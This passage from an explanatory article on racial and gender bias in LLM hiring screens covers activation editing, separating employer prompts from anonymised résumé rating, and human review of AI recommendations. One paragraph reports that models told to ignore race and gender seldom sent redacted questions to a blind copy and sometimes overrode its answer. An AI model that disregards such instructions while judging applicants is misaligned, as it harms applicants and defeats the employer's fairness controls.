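Exam scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With the simple prompt, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points, which is the figure the researchers emphasise. With Meta's description, the changes ranged from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 13.5.

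They attribute these larger changes mainly to the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, correcting bias can explain only about half of the change. Its racial gap was 10.3 points and its gender gap 2.6, so raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have added roughly 6.5 points to the average. The edit also made the model more lenient, which accounts for the other 7 points. Leniency alone probably didn't close the gap, though, since a model that interviews 67% of applicants could still heavily favour one group.

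Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different kind of edit. In one layer of Gemma 2B, they trained a search procedure to find 500 of the 2,048 dimensions that seemed to encode an applicant's race. Swapping this part of the activation between two applicants usually had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. Replacing it with an average across applicants cut the bias score by 57% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. In Llama, averaging cut the score by 32% for admissions but didn't help with hiring.

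The edit built for admissions also worked for hiring in Gemma, but it failed when the same admissions profile was presented as a bulleted list. In that format, Gemma admitted about 41% of applicants before the edit and under 4% after it. The two teams used different models, edited different parts of them and measured bias differently, so we can't tell why one edit carried over to new prompts better than the other. Both results come from models released by early 2025, and an employer would need to test either edit before relying on it with a new model or prompt.

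Most employers couldn't apply such an edit themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to customers. A developer could offer an edited version, but it would need directions for more contrasts than Black and White or male and female. Correcting for those two may have no effect on how the model treats applicants with a disability, for example.

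### Checking whether tailoring survived

MMLU doesn't test whether a model adapts its decisions to an employer. A model could answer questions about law and medicine as well as before, yet no longer give weight to experience with confidential records when a hospital asks for it. An unchanged interview rate doesn't show that tailoring was kept either, since a model that had started choosing at random could have the same rate.

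The test across several employer contexts would provide the missing measurement, if the employer ran it before and after applying the remedy. In that example, the hospital's sentence about confidential records raised the value of relevant experience by 30 points for group A and 15 points for group B. Suppose two remedies give these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +30 points | +15 points |
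| First remedy | +23 points | +22 points |
| Second remedy | +2 points | +2 points |

Both remedies make the same experience count about equally, but the second does so by making the model almost ignore the hospital's requirement. A reasonable target is the unedited model's response to the same résumés with names and other group signals removed. The employer should also check criterion validity, as Castleman and colleagues define it, under each employer description to make sure the model still prefers better-qualified applicants.

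Karvonen and Marks made no such comparison. Their prompts also contained few job requirements, so there was little tailoring for the edit to damage. Their results show that editing can close a gap caused by a careers page, but leave open whether the edited model would still distinguish a good hospital programmer from a good games programmer.

### Keeping the employer and the applicant apart

An employer description can directly change how much a name affects the model's decision only if the model processes both together. The employer can avoid this by dividing the work. First, the model receives the job advertisement and the employer description, but no applicants, and lists the requirements with weights. A person checks the list against what the job needs. Then, in a new session without the employer description, the model rates an anonymous résumé on each requirement. Ordinary software combines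 the ratings.

This arrangement keeps tailoring because the tailoring is in the written weights, which are the same for everyone. Vague text about making an impact has no effect unless someone can turn it into a requirement.

No study has directly tested the whole procedure in hiring, but there is some evidence for its parts. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried settling the relevant facts before introducing gender. Models had to decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence where a driver offers a teacher a lift but "she had an accident on the way". They often chose the teacher because they associate teaching with women. The researchers first asked the model whether the driver or the teacher was more likely to have had the accident, then gave it its own answer along with the original question.

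In one comparison, GPT-4 was about 19 points more accurate when the correct answer fitted a gender stereotype than when it didn't. Telling the model to assume that both occupations had equal numbers of men and women left the gap at about 18 points. Settling the facts first cut it to about 5 and also improved accuracy, so the model hadn't become fairer by guessing. The benefit could be smaller in hiring, because whether someone is good at managing a team is less clear-cut than who was driving.

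Christian and Mazor's experiment shows why the second prompt needs a new session. Models that had already seen someone's race and gender could not reproduce the answers they gave without that information, even when told to consider only the redacted text. The researchers therefore let the models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. If the redaction is complete, the copy can't react to the person's race or gender.

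It is safer to have an employer's software do this step than to leave it to the model. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself only 24% of the time, and a third of its requests to the copy still contained gendered pronouns. When told not to discriminate, it almost never consulted a copy. Models also sometimes overrode the blind answer. Software can remove the details every time and use the blind answer directly.

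Separating the prompts doesn't guarantee equal gaps at every employer. Suppose the model rates group A half a point higher than equally qualified people in group B on leadership, perhaps because of how they describe themselves, but rates both groups equally on programming. If w is the weight an employer gives to leadership, then

gap = w × 0.5.

An employer that gives leadership a weight of 10% would have a gap of 0.05 points, and one that gives it 60% would have a gap of 0.3 points. But the cause is easier to find than with a single combined prompt. A vendor can test the leadership ratings once and correct them for all its customers, instead of having to test every employer description.

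### Does human review help?

Most employers keep a person involved in rejecting applicants. In 2024, about 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, according to a survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The study tested whether reviewers correct a biased system by asking 528 people to choose three of five applicants to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers controlled. The applicants were all men, and their names and memberships suggested their race.

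*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the system recommended only one racial group, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed the bias. The article suggests that people may notice such bias, but not enough to overcome it.

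Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people link race with status. Taking the test first raised the selection of applicants who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job by up to 13%. This could offset a system's stereotyped recommendations. But most recent models with a racial gap favour Black applicants, so for a high-status job the test might push reviewers further toward the applicants the model already favours.

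Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of them works. Recruiters could search a database of more than 180,000 CVs either on their own or after looking at a list of candidates recommended by the system. Recruiters who searched on their own produced lists that were fairer by gender than the system's, and those who used the recommendations first produced the fairest lists.

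The system was a tool for matching CVs to advertisements, not a chatbot, and the recruiters decided when to use it. They may have used it more for jobs where a balanced list was easier to find, so the comparison doesn't prove that combining the two caused the improvement. Conditions also differed from the American experiment. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, who viewed about 106 CVs per job instead of choosing among five.

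These differences suggest that human review works better when the reviewer can find applicants the model missed. A manager who receives only a shortlist can't reconsider a rejected applicant, and the model's written reasons are unlikely to reveal a bias. The employer could instead give reviewers a random sample of all applications, including rejected ones, with the names and the model's decisions hidden. The model's decisions then can't sway the reviewers, and the employer can compare the two sets of decisions.
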